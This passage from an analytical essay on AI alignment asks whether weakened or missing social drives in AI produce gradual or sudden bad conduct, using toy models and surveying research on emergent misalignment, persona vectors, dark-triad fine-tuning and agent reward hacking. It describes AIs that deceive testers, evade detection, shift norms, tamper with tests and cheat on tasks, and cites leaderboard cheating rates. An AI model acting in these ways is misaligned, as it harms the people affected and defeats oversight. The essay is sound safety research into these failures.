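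The pessimist more or less accepts this, but complains that it isn't airtight and that nobody knows where the range is. Another gap is the assumption that sympathy, as it gets stronger, becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. A simple example, not from Byrnes, shows how this could fail.

Suppose an AI can leave an unhappy man alone, help him in a way he welcomes, or force him into a machine that gives him constant pleasure. Helping raises his pleasure by 10, and the machine raises it by 100. Either action takes effort, which carries a penalty of 2 for the AI. The man objects to the machine, so Approval Reward imposes a further penalty of 54 for using it. Let s be the AI's concern weight, here the strength of its Sympathy Reward.

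- Leaving him alone is worth 0.
- Helping is worth 10s − 2.
- The machine is worth 100s − 56.

The AI helps him if its sympathy, s, is between 0.2 and 0.6. It ignores him if s is below that range and uses the machine if s is above it. Increasing s from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore makes the AI more dangerous. The next table shows how the range depends on the rest of the design.

| Version | Helps him if s is | Forces him if s is above |
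|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Approval Reward half as strong | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Approval Reward a quarter as strong | never | 0.16 |
| Machine gives ten times as much pleasure | never | 0.06 |

In the last two versions, no amount of sympathy works. As sympathy increases, the AI goes straight from ignoring the man to forcing him into the machine. The numbers are arbitrary, and a reward for being thanked would make the AI more willing to help. But the example shows that the right amount of sympathy depends on the amount of Approval Reward and on what the AI can do.

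People are the best evidence that a workable range exists. Most of them have some sympathy, and hardly anyone wants to put their neighbours into pleasure machines by force. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward pushes people slightly in that direction, and he mentions lobotomies as a historical example, but Approval Reward usually outweighs it. This is reassuring about human drives in people with human abilities, but a far more capable AI would have options like the one in the last row.

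Power might also weaken Approval Reward. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed. If honesty depends on that picture, an AI clever enough to rule out discovery might lose its reason to be honest. On reflection, Byrnes thinks he cares more about being an honest person than about getting caught. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that such motives can survive a great difference in power, but only if developers set them up correctly, and he has only a rough idea of how to do that.

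### Whether people are the right sample

The main objection to predicting machine callousness from human callousness is that the taxometric studies may include nobody who lacks a whole social circuit. One reason to expect this is that the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and hunger, so a mutation that badly disrupted them would often be fatal. In software, an engineer can leave out the whole sympathy circuit and the rest of the program will still work.

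Brake measurements from 10,000 used cars would form a continuum, with stopping distance increasing as the brake pads wear down, but they would be a poor guide to a car that left the factory with no brakes.

An AGI would also have a very different upbringing from a child's. A child depends on other people for years, and one who hits somebody usually learns how being hit feels. An AGI might think a hundred times faster than its teachers and never need anyone's protection. So, as Byrnes warns, even a perfect copy of the innate drives could lead to different behaviour.

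People in AI safety have long worried that psychopaths are the wrong comparison. *Notes on Psychopathy*, which the writer Gwern compiled in 2012, considered whether one could dismiss psychopaths as "broken" and irrelevant to AI. If they were instead healthy, capable people who were amoral, that would suggest that human values are fragile and that we shouldn't expect an AI to be nice by default. The dial theory treats psychopaths as working human minds, which makes them more relevant to AI in this sense but less useful for predicting what happens when a part is missing.

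A defender of the comparison can reply that, in Byrnes's model, deleting the link has the same effect on the reward as setting its strength to zero, and an agent with a strength of zero should have nearly the same motives as one with a strength of 0.01. Some people may already be close to zero, if Byrnes is right that some psychopaths feel little or no Approval Reward. They may be a reasonable guide to how an AI without the link would regard others, even though the AI would lack it because of an engineer's mistake rather than a rare combination of genes.

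This reply, which Byrnes doesn't make, works for a weak reward and fairly well for an absent link. It doesn't work for a reversed label, which makes the reward's strength negative rather than zero. It is also weak for an AI with strong Sympathy Reward and no Approval Reward. If low arousal causes sociopathy, the people with the least Approval Reward also have very little Sympathy Reward, so they can't show how Sympathy Reward behaves without Approval Reward. The closest human case may be autism. Byrnes thinks many autistic people have an especially weak drive to be liked but fairly typical compassion, and they clearly don't force pleasure on others. That is mildly encouraging, but their drive to be liked is weak rather than missing, and no human has had the power of the AI he is worried about.

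Engineers could also create the sample that psychologists lack. The strength of a reward is a number in a program, so they could train one AI with Sympathy Reward at full strength, others at 90% and 80%, and others with a single component removed. Comparing them would show which faults have gradual effects, at least in the systems tested. Byrnes expects training to be fast enough for many attempts, but he says his plan still needs test protocols. The tests would have to start with AIs too weak to deceive their testers, because a ruthless AI would have good reason to imitate a kind one. The results might therefore not hold for more capable versions.

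## How a gradual loss of concern can produce abrupt changes in conduct

Suppose engineers trained a series of AIs, each with slightly weaker sympathy than the last. Their concern for people might decline smoothly, but their conduct might not, because an agent usually has to choose between separate options, such as keeping or breaking a promise.

### One temptation

Suppose an agent can gain 10 by dealing fairly with someone, or 14 by exploiting them, which causes them a loss of 8. The agent's concern weight, w, ranges from 0, where the agent ignores the other person's loss, to 1, where it counts that loss as fully as its own. Exploiting the other person is worth 14 − 8w to the agent, so it exploits them when 14 − 8w is more than 10, that is, when w is below .5.

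| Concern weight | Value of exploiting | Exact chooser | Erratic chooser's chance of exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | deals fairly | 2% |
| .55 | 9.6 | deals fairly | 40% |
| .45 | 10.4 | exploits | 60% |
| 0 | 14.0 | exploits | 98% |

A fall from 1.0 to .55 removes nearly half of the agent's concern without changing what an exact chooser does. A further fall to .45 reverses the choice.

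The last column is for an agent that makes mistakes. Its chance of exploiting someone follows a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is how much better exploiting is than dealing fairly. This agent's conduct worsens gradually and gives plenty of warning, since it already exploits people 40% of the time at .55. People choose erratically, which may be one reason their conduct seldom changes all at once. An AI that weighed its options more consistently would give less warning.

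A tester could still detect the loss of concern by raising the payment for exploitation until the agent accepts. The agent accepts when the payment exceeds 10 + 8w, which is 18 at full concern (w = 1) but 14.4 at w = .55. The test works only if the agent behaves during it as it would elsewhere.

### Many temptations

Even an exact chooser gets worse gradually over many different choices. In the example above, the agent gains an extra 4 by doing 8 units of harm, or .5 per unit, and it gives in when this ratio is higher than w. It could also face five temptations, with extra gains of .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9 per unit of harm.

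| Concern weight | Temptations the agent takes | Number taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 0 |
| .8 | .9 | 1 |
| .6 | .7, .9 | 2 |
| .4 | .5, .7, .9 | 3 |
| .2 | .3, .5, .7, .9 | 4 |

Conduct changes in smaller steps when there are more temptations. With 1,000 temptations spaced evenly between 0 and 1, each fall of .01 in the concern weight would add about ten bad acts. People ordinarily face temptations of many sizes, so a continuum of callousness should usually produce a continuum of bad conduct. However, nobody has properly tested whether offenders' conduct jumps at some level of psychopathy.

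The number of bad acts can be a misleading measure of harm, though. If four of the five temptations are petty thefts and the one at .5 is a murder, most of the harm occurs when w falls below .5.

The smoothing also depends on how much individuals differ in their concern for others, and AIs may differ less than people do. Suppose 10,000 people face the first temptation, and their concern weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of .2. If the average weight falls from .55 to .45, the share who exploit rises from 40% to 60%. If 10,000 identical copies of an AI face the same temptation and their weight falls from .55 to .45, the share rises from 0% to 100%.

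### Higher stakes and greater power

In these examples the agent's concern grows in proportion to the harm. Another agent might have a fixed reluctance to hurt anyone, equal to 10 whether the harm is large or small. The table compares this agent with one whose concern weight is .55, as the stakes rise.

| Extra gain | Harm to others | Deterrent if concern is proportional | Deterrent if reluctance is fixed | Who exploits |
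|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 10 | neither |
| 12 | 24 | 13.2 | 10 | only the agent with fixed reluctance |
| 400 | 800 | 440 | 10 | only the agent with fixed reluctance |

At the lowest stakes, fixed reluctance looks safer because it exceeds the temptation by 6, while proportional concern exceeds it by only 0.4. A test with small bribes would therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order. The agent with fixed reluctance doesn't change between the first row and the last. Greater power gave it an opportunity large enough to expose a weakness it always had. Similarly, a shop assistant who would never take £20 from the till might not turn down a safe chance to take £2 million.

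Fear of getting caught is even less reliable. If the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is 10, the same as the fixed reluctance. A more capable agent might reduce the chance of detection to 1%, which would cut the expected penalty to 1 just as the possible gains were growing. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI that only wants to avoid getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan.

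Evidence from people with great power is mixed. Byrnes imagines a pessimist who points out that people start behaving badly when nobody can check them, and an optimist who replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. One ruler proves little, especially one whose power had limits, but his example does suggest that some people's restraint depends on more than the risk of punishment.

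Proportional concern has a different weakness. A more powerful agent has more options, and each one is another chance for the gain to outweigh the agent's concern. Suppose the gain per unit of harm from each new option is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with a concern weight of .8 will resist a single option 80% of the time, but it will resist all of ten such options only 11% of the time. Only an agent with a weight of 1 is safe regardless of the number of options, and only because the gain from these options never exceeds the harm to others.

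An agent can also do great harm through a series of small acts. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with pleasure but also wants to follow society's norms. It might shift those norms little by little until they permitted what it wanted. For example, a rule against reducing people's freedom by more than 1% a month would still let an AI remove 70% of it in ten years. The optimist replies that an AI that really cared about the norms would notice the pattern and object. That seems right if the AI cares where the norms are heading, but an AI that only checked each act against the current rules would find no violation.

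### Whether slightly wrong values ruin everything

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about a larger version of this problem, which is whether a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would make the future slightly worse or worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by a mind with nearly all human values could easily be worthless. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay one ideal experience forever. Another might want the feelings that come with discovery and friendship, but not care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. A third might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thought that several different omissions, though not all, would each be enough to make the future worthless. His *In Praise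 of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value, so an AI without sympathy would be one of these cases.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that these examples all set some part of human values to zero, so they show little about smaller errors. She thinks smaller errors are more likely when an AI learns from a lot of data. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but an AI trained on photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. She challenges those who disagree to describe a slight error in values that would be a catastrophe.

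A simple model, not from either of them, shows how such an error might look. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between making people happy and keeping them free. A good life needs both, so the value to people is the square root of the product of the two amounts. The best division is 50 each.

| The AI's values | Spent on happiness | Spent on freedom | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
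| correct | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| freedom has 10% too little weight | 52.6 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| freedom has no weight | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| freedom has 10% too little weight, and either good can replace the other | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second row supports Grace and the third supports Yudkowsky. The fourth is the hard case. This AI counts each unit of happiness as 1 and each unit of freedom as 0.9, and it doesn't understand that people need some of each, so it puts everything it can into happiness. If it could move only one unit away from an even split, the value would fall from 50 to 49.99, and nobody would notice the mistake. If it controlled all 100 units, it would destroy everything that people value.

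The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the general form of this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two sets of values may agree closely about the options that come up in ordinary life. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of options for the one that scores highest on its own values, and the two sets may disagree about options in that larger range. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, since somebody would have to show when and why the agreement fails. In the table, it fails because the AI has the wrong idea of how two goods combine, whereas a wrong weight alone does almost no damage.

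Both sides can draw some evidence from human disagreement. Grace points out that people differ in their values, probably even after long reflection, so human values are a region rather than a single point. Letting an AI with values in that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide it. She adds that a wider range of values is tolerable as long as incentives restrain those who hold them, as they do most of the nastier members of society, but she expects this range to be narrower for more capable agents.

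Carlsmith agrees that people differ and asks what follows if value is fragile. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with blissful lives in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. So the argument may imply that most people, like most AIs, would create a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks many people would do far better with the future than an AI that cared only about paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him about people needs to explain why the argument applies to AIs but not to people.

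AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* argues that differences in values that allow cooperation today could lead to disastrous outcomes if people had enough power. A utilitarian and a Christian can work together against poverty now. With enough power, though, one might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems and the other might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. The page offers the counterargument that people might come to agree after enough reflection, but nobody knows whether they would. Human variation is therefore reassuring about small differences in values among agents of roughly equal power, but we have very little experience with larger differences in values or power.

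Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, take a position closer to Yudkowsky's. They suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that one bad flaw can lose most of it, even in a world that everyone approves of. Small errors also reduce the value, but gradually. If there are ten factors and each reaches 90% of its best level, the future has 35% of its possible value. If each reaches 99%, it has 90%, and if any factor is zero, the future has no value. A companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, warns against inferring that good futures are unlikely because the target is narrow. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, for example, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for one that could.

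Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different statement of the case for AI risk avoids them. Grace concedes that training might accidentally produce an AI that only pretends to have the intended values and whose real values could be almost anything.

Her comparison with faces seems fairly convincing for an AI that learns its values from examples, but it is less convincing for Byrnes's proposal, in which programmers write the reward function themselves. The programmers are more like the child drawing from memory, and could leave out a whole drive.

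### Near misses

Some flawed copies might be worse than no copy. Brian Tomasik discusses such "near misses" on his website, Reducing Suffering. His simplest example is an AI that has learned human values perfectly but has a minus sign in the wrong place, so it tries to bring about whatever people hate most. With that error, a more accurate copy does more harm. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it wouldn't aim to make anyone suffer.

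In the first temptation, the reversed AI has a concern weight of −1. It would harm the other person even if it gained nothing, and would give up as much as 8 to do so. One wrong symbol turns full concern into this reversed concern, without an intermediate stage of mild callousness.

A similar error occurred during the 2016 American presidential campaign, when an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked by email whether a warning about Podesta's account was real. A campaign staffer replied that it was "legitimate", and later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers who had sent the warning got into the account. Tomasik notes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

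Tomasik calls the reversed sign a toy example and mentions obvious precautions, such as having independent teams specify the AI's values. He thinks a subtler error is slightly more realistic. An AI told to fill the universe with happy minds might misunderstand happiness a little and create vast numbers of minds with depression or other mental illnesses. This would involve far less suffering than the reversed sign, because the AI wouldn't be aiming to cause suffering.

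Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve that starts at zero when nobody tries to give an AI human values, rises as people partly succeed, and returns to zero when they succeed completely. If that's right, improving a poor copy could make things worse before it made them better. But the curve covers only this one risk. An indifferent AI might also cause enormous suffering, for instance by running simulations of people in agony because the results were useful, whereas a near-miss AI might be close enough to human values to avoid the worst kinds. Tomasik says he has no firm opinion about which is more dangerous overall.

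### How learning can widen a small difference

So far the concern weight has stayed fixed while the agent acts. If the agent learns from what it does, a small initial difference can grow into a large one.

Two agents with concern weights of .52 and .48 face the original choice between gaining 10 fairly and 14 by exploitation. The first deals fairly and the second exploits, although a test of concern at this point would show almost no difference between them. If each fair deal earns gratitude that raises the agent's concern by .02, and each exploitation loses the agent a friend and lowers its concern by .02, then after 24 rounds the first agent has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0.

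If a population began with concern weights in an unbroken range around .5, and experience had this effect on everyone, the population would split into two separate groups. A taxometric test would find a class, although no gene or injury had set its members apart. Paul Meehl speculated about such classes in 1992 and called them environment-mold taxa. Haslam and colleagues revived the idea to explain the psychological classes with the best evidence. Apart from autism, their candidates all involve particular behaviours or preferences, such as drinking, gambling, explosive anger and sexual attraction to children. They suggest that these classes may form through learning, as something strongly rewarding leads people to do more and more of it. A gambler who wins early, for example, bets more and has less time and money for anything else. The evidence is thin, because most of the candidates have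 only one independent replication.

Learning can also shrink a difference. If other people's rewards and punishments move each agent's concern a tenth of the remaining distance towards .8 every round, then after 24 rounds both agents are at about .78, and the gap between them has fallen from .04 to .003. Callousness in people looks more like this, or like a mild version of the first case, because taxometric studies have mostly found no separate class of callous people, even among adult prisoners, who have had decades to drift apart.

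An AI's experience could either offset a small loss of concern or magnify it. If an AI sometimes looked away from suffering because that felt better, as people do, a slightly weaker reward from sympathy could lead it to practice sympathy much less. Pride can also strengthen a preference. In Byrnes's example, Bob happens to love wine, comes to admire people who know a lot about it, then wants to be like them, and ends up taking pride in being a connoisseur. Byrnes hopes to use the same process to turn an AI's dislike of confusion into pride in being honest and clear. The process could presumably also turn an AI's slight taste for getting its own way into pride in being ruthless.

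Parents, friends and courts correct people who start to go wrong, and they can do so because nobody is much stronger than everyone else combined. Developers could correct a weak AI in the same way, by checking its concern for others repeatedly during training and intervening when it began to fall. Once an AI was powerful enough to ignore correction, developers could no longer restore its concern, and what it learned from its successes could start to reduce that concern again.

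## Whether language models turn bad by degrees or all at once

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI with copied social instincts, so nobody can weaken those instincts to see what happens. The closest experiments use language models, which are only loosely comparable. A language model learns from human writing, including writing about swindlers, tyrants and bullies. A model that starts to behave badly may be imitating such people, whereas an AI with a flawed copy of human instincts would lack something that normally restrains people. These experiments therefore can't show what an AI with a missing drive or a reversed label would do. But they do let researchers push a model in a bad direction a little at a time and examine it after every step, which nobody could do to a person.

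### How one bad habit spreads

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes them arguing for AI dominance, giving unsafe advice and acting deceptively. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to unrelated conduct *emergent misalignment*. Matched control data did not cause it, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), so damage from fine-tuning in general can't be the whole explanation.

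Rao and colleagues used what is now the usual test. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a rate of 26.8% on unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after bad advice about extreme sports, and 34.5% after risky financial advice. For insecure code, *Position* (2026) cites a later experiment that found a rate of 4.01%. It also reports rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model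 has learned anything malicious.

Even the worst of these models gave misaligned answers only about a third of the time. That could mean every question had a one in three chance of a bad answer, or that a few questions nearly always produced one. The questions do seem to matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

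Misalignment also seems to have more than one dimension, as psychopathy does. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make harmful recommendations.

### How a cutoff can make a slope look like a cliff

Counting the answers that score below 30 can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model's scores for values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each round of bad training lowers the average by 10.

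| Average score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The average falls by the same amount at each step, but the misalignment rate barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A researcher who saw only the misalignment rates in the right-hand column might conclude that the model had turned bad all at once.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that the choice of cutoff affects real results too. When the researchers repeated their main evaluation with cutoffs from 50 to 90, the misalignment rates changed, but fine-tuning still moved them in the same direction. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) deals with this problem by converting rates to a probit scale, which measures how far the average is from the cutoff in standard deviations. On this scale, the rates in the table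 become −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, so the even steps reappear.

### Evidence for a sudden change

The best-known evidence for a sudden change comes from a 2025 paper by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. They froze the original model's weights and trained a tiny add-on, called a rank-1 adapter, that pushes the model's internal activity in a single direction. They then tracked how that direction changed during training.

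Rao and colleagues explain that, at each training step, the researcher compares the adapter with its versions five steps earlier and five steps later. If the adapter is moving in a straight line, the earlier and later versions lie in opposite directions from the current one, and the cosine of the angle between those directions is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1, so a spike in the graph marks a sharp turn.

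*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, summarises the findings of Turner's team. Across several model families and sizes, the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The jump was in the model's internals, although it also affected how misalignment changed with scaling. According to the paper, the model's behaviour changed some time after the gradients that drive training peaked. If so, developers who monitored a model's internals might get some warning.

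Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the internal jump and mostly failed. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Its behavior worsened soon after the first round of risky training began. In the simplest version of the experiment, the adapter turned sharply at about step 200, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers. Later rounds produced many peaks and troughs rather than a repeatable jump, whether the model was getting better or worse.

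At first they also seemed to have found a switch in the other direction. About 40 examples of safe advice made the model behave well again, and another round of risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the model could turn bad again. Some of the apparently lasting change in character was a side effect of answer length.

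Sharp jumps in behavior occur in other kinds of training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied β, a setting in preference training that controls how closely a model must stay to its starting point. In one model, Mistral-7B, performance on logic tests reversed within a narrow range of β. The result also depended on the order of the settings, as in the earlier example of the man who stays hostile after the pressure on him has gone. Two other models of similar size did not show this pattern, and because the tests covered logic, they are not direct evidence about a model's concern for people.

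### Evidence for a gradual change

Zhang and colleagues compared how well models had learned their bad examples with how they behaved elsewhere. They measured learning by the *loss*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting its training data. For most combinations of model and data, misalignment rose smoothly and logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss came with roughly the same increase in misalignment. They also tried several training schedules, but none produced a model that had learned the bad financial advice without the wider misconduct.

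This result doesn't rule out a sudden change during training. The loss can drop sharply within a few steps, as it did in some of Zhang and colleagues' runs. Conduct would then worsen just as quickly, even though a model whose loss had fallen halfway would be about halfway bad. How often developers check the model matters more to them than whether the change is gradual or sudden.

Another way to look for a threshold is to mix good and bad examples in different proportions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They tested each model on its own subject and on the usual questions about values. In finance, health and law, moral alignment fell noticeably only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. In code, mixing in bad examples had no effect on moral alignment.

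The paper concludes that training on 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic drop in safety, but this overstates its results, where the effect of such small amounts is reported as insignificant. The results suggest that a model can be trained on a lot of bad data with little change in its values, then get worse quickly as the proportion rises. A developer who tested a model trained on half bad data might therefore see almost nothing wrong. The study tested only five proportions, so it can't distinguish a true threshold from a steep curve.

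The best evidence that a model's character can vary smoothly comes from *persona vectors*, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method:

1. Researchers start from a description of a trait, such as "evil", and use it to prompt the model both to show the trait and to suppress it.
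2. They record the model's internal activity in both conditions and average it.
3. They subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, is the persona vector.
4. While the model is writing, they add αv to its activity. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

The number α can be adjusted gradually. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that reviews this research, also uses persona vectors to help explain why the effects of narrow training spread. Moving the whole model towards "evil" apparently reduces the loss more efficiently than teaching it to misbehave only when it writes code. OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion when they compared a misaligned model with the original and found that the biggest difference was a "toxic persona" direction. Adding such a direction produced misalignment, and subtracting one suppressed it.

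Researchers can now control the average strength of a language model's traits fairly precisely. In *Persona Dosing* (2026), the user describes a trait and requests an average score, and the method chooses an intervention to match. But an average doesn't show whether the trait changed gradually or abruptly. A model that scores 50 out of 100 for cruelty might be mildly cruel in every answer, or kind in half of them and vicious in the rest. These interventions also show only that an experimenter can change a trait by degrees, not that ordinary training would.

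The persona vectors that can strengthen or weaken a trait seem to form early and gradually. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at successive points in a model's initial training, when it was still only learning to predict text. Vectors from early in that training could still steer the finished model, and later training to make the model helpful did not replace them. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore probably adjusts vectors that already exist, which makes the result more like a human drive that is unusually strong or weak than like one that is missing.

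These models may represent empathy along a scale. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 versions of a small model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. It reports that the versions' behaviour varied along six factors, and that only one of these, empathy, also appeared in their internal activity more clearly than chance would explain.

### Training models on a psychopathy questionnaire

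Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, made the most direct link between language models and human callousness. They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which psychologists call the dark triad. Each training example paired a questionnaire statement with the most extreme answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The data sets were tiny, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism and 64 for psychopathy. Twenty of the psychopathy statements broke OpenAI's usage rules, so the team had to drop them for that company's models.

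The researchers then gave the models different questionnaires, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie. The table compares the original models with those trained on the psychopathy questionnaire.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Understanding of others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Freedom from pleasure in others' pain (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
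| Endorses harm that brings no greater good | 22.3% | 50.2% |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.53 |

The models became more callous without losing their understanding of other people, which is also how psychologists describe many psychopaths. Training on one dark trait also strengthened the others. The models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher for psychopathy (3.86) than the models trained on psychopathy did. These results all come from the models' answers to questionnaires and imaginary situations, and a model that has learned to give villainous answers to one questionnaire may just be doing the same on the next.

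The training data contained only extreme answers, so the study can't show whether milder answers would have produced milder traits. Training on the opposite answers made the models nicer than they had been, lowering their average score for the three traits from 2.73 to 1.89. The traits can therefore move in either direction from their usual level.

The spread of the scores is some evidence of a more abrupt change. For pleasure in others' pain, the standard deviation was 0.36 before training and 1.68 after training on psychopathy. Scores between 1 and 5 that form a single hump can't have a standard deviation above 1.33, so these scores almost certainly bunched towards the two ends, with some versions becoming extremely callous and others hardly changing. But the figures combine seven models, and the training may have affected some of them less than others. In that case the two humps would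 be another product of mixing groups, like the false classes in some studies of psychopathy.

### Cheating in current models

Two recent measures of AI agents' behavior test for cheating rather than callousness. Either can occur without the other, since an agent that cares about people might still cheat on a test it considers pointless, and a callous agent might follow every rule while somebody is watching. The measures are useful here because they show how much behavior can vary between models and within a single model.

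The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file involves some disregard for others, but tampering with a scoring program also counts as cheating.

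| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates cover most of the range, with no obvious division between models that cheat and models that don't. This is weak evidence for a continuum, since Gray Swan tested only 20 models and the estimates are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also can't show whether a model cheats occasionally in all of them or constantly in a few.

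Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a single model's behavior can change almost completely with its situation. He gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see a record of their teammates' work that included an accepted cheat.

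In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it for agents in teams with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did.

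The models' weights didn't change during these experiments, so their underlying dispositions presumably didn't either. The agents seem to have learned that cheating was permitted, how to do it, or both. In terms of the earlier example, their concern weight stayed the same while the temptation changed. Identical copies also tend to start cheating together, which helps explain why the rates rose so steeply.

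Permission had a more graded effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Vaid trained a probe to detect whether the model's internal activity resembled that of a model told it could cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label.

Not every model cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, although it sometimes cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. Warnings from honest teammates could also reduce cheating by the other models. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning about the faulty test, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

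Within a single conversation, the cheating also carried over to new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%.
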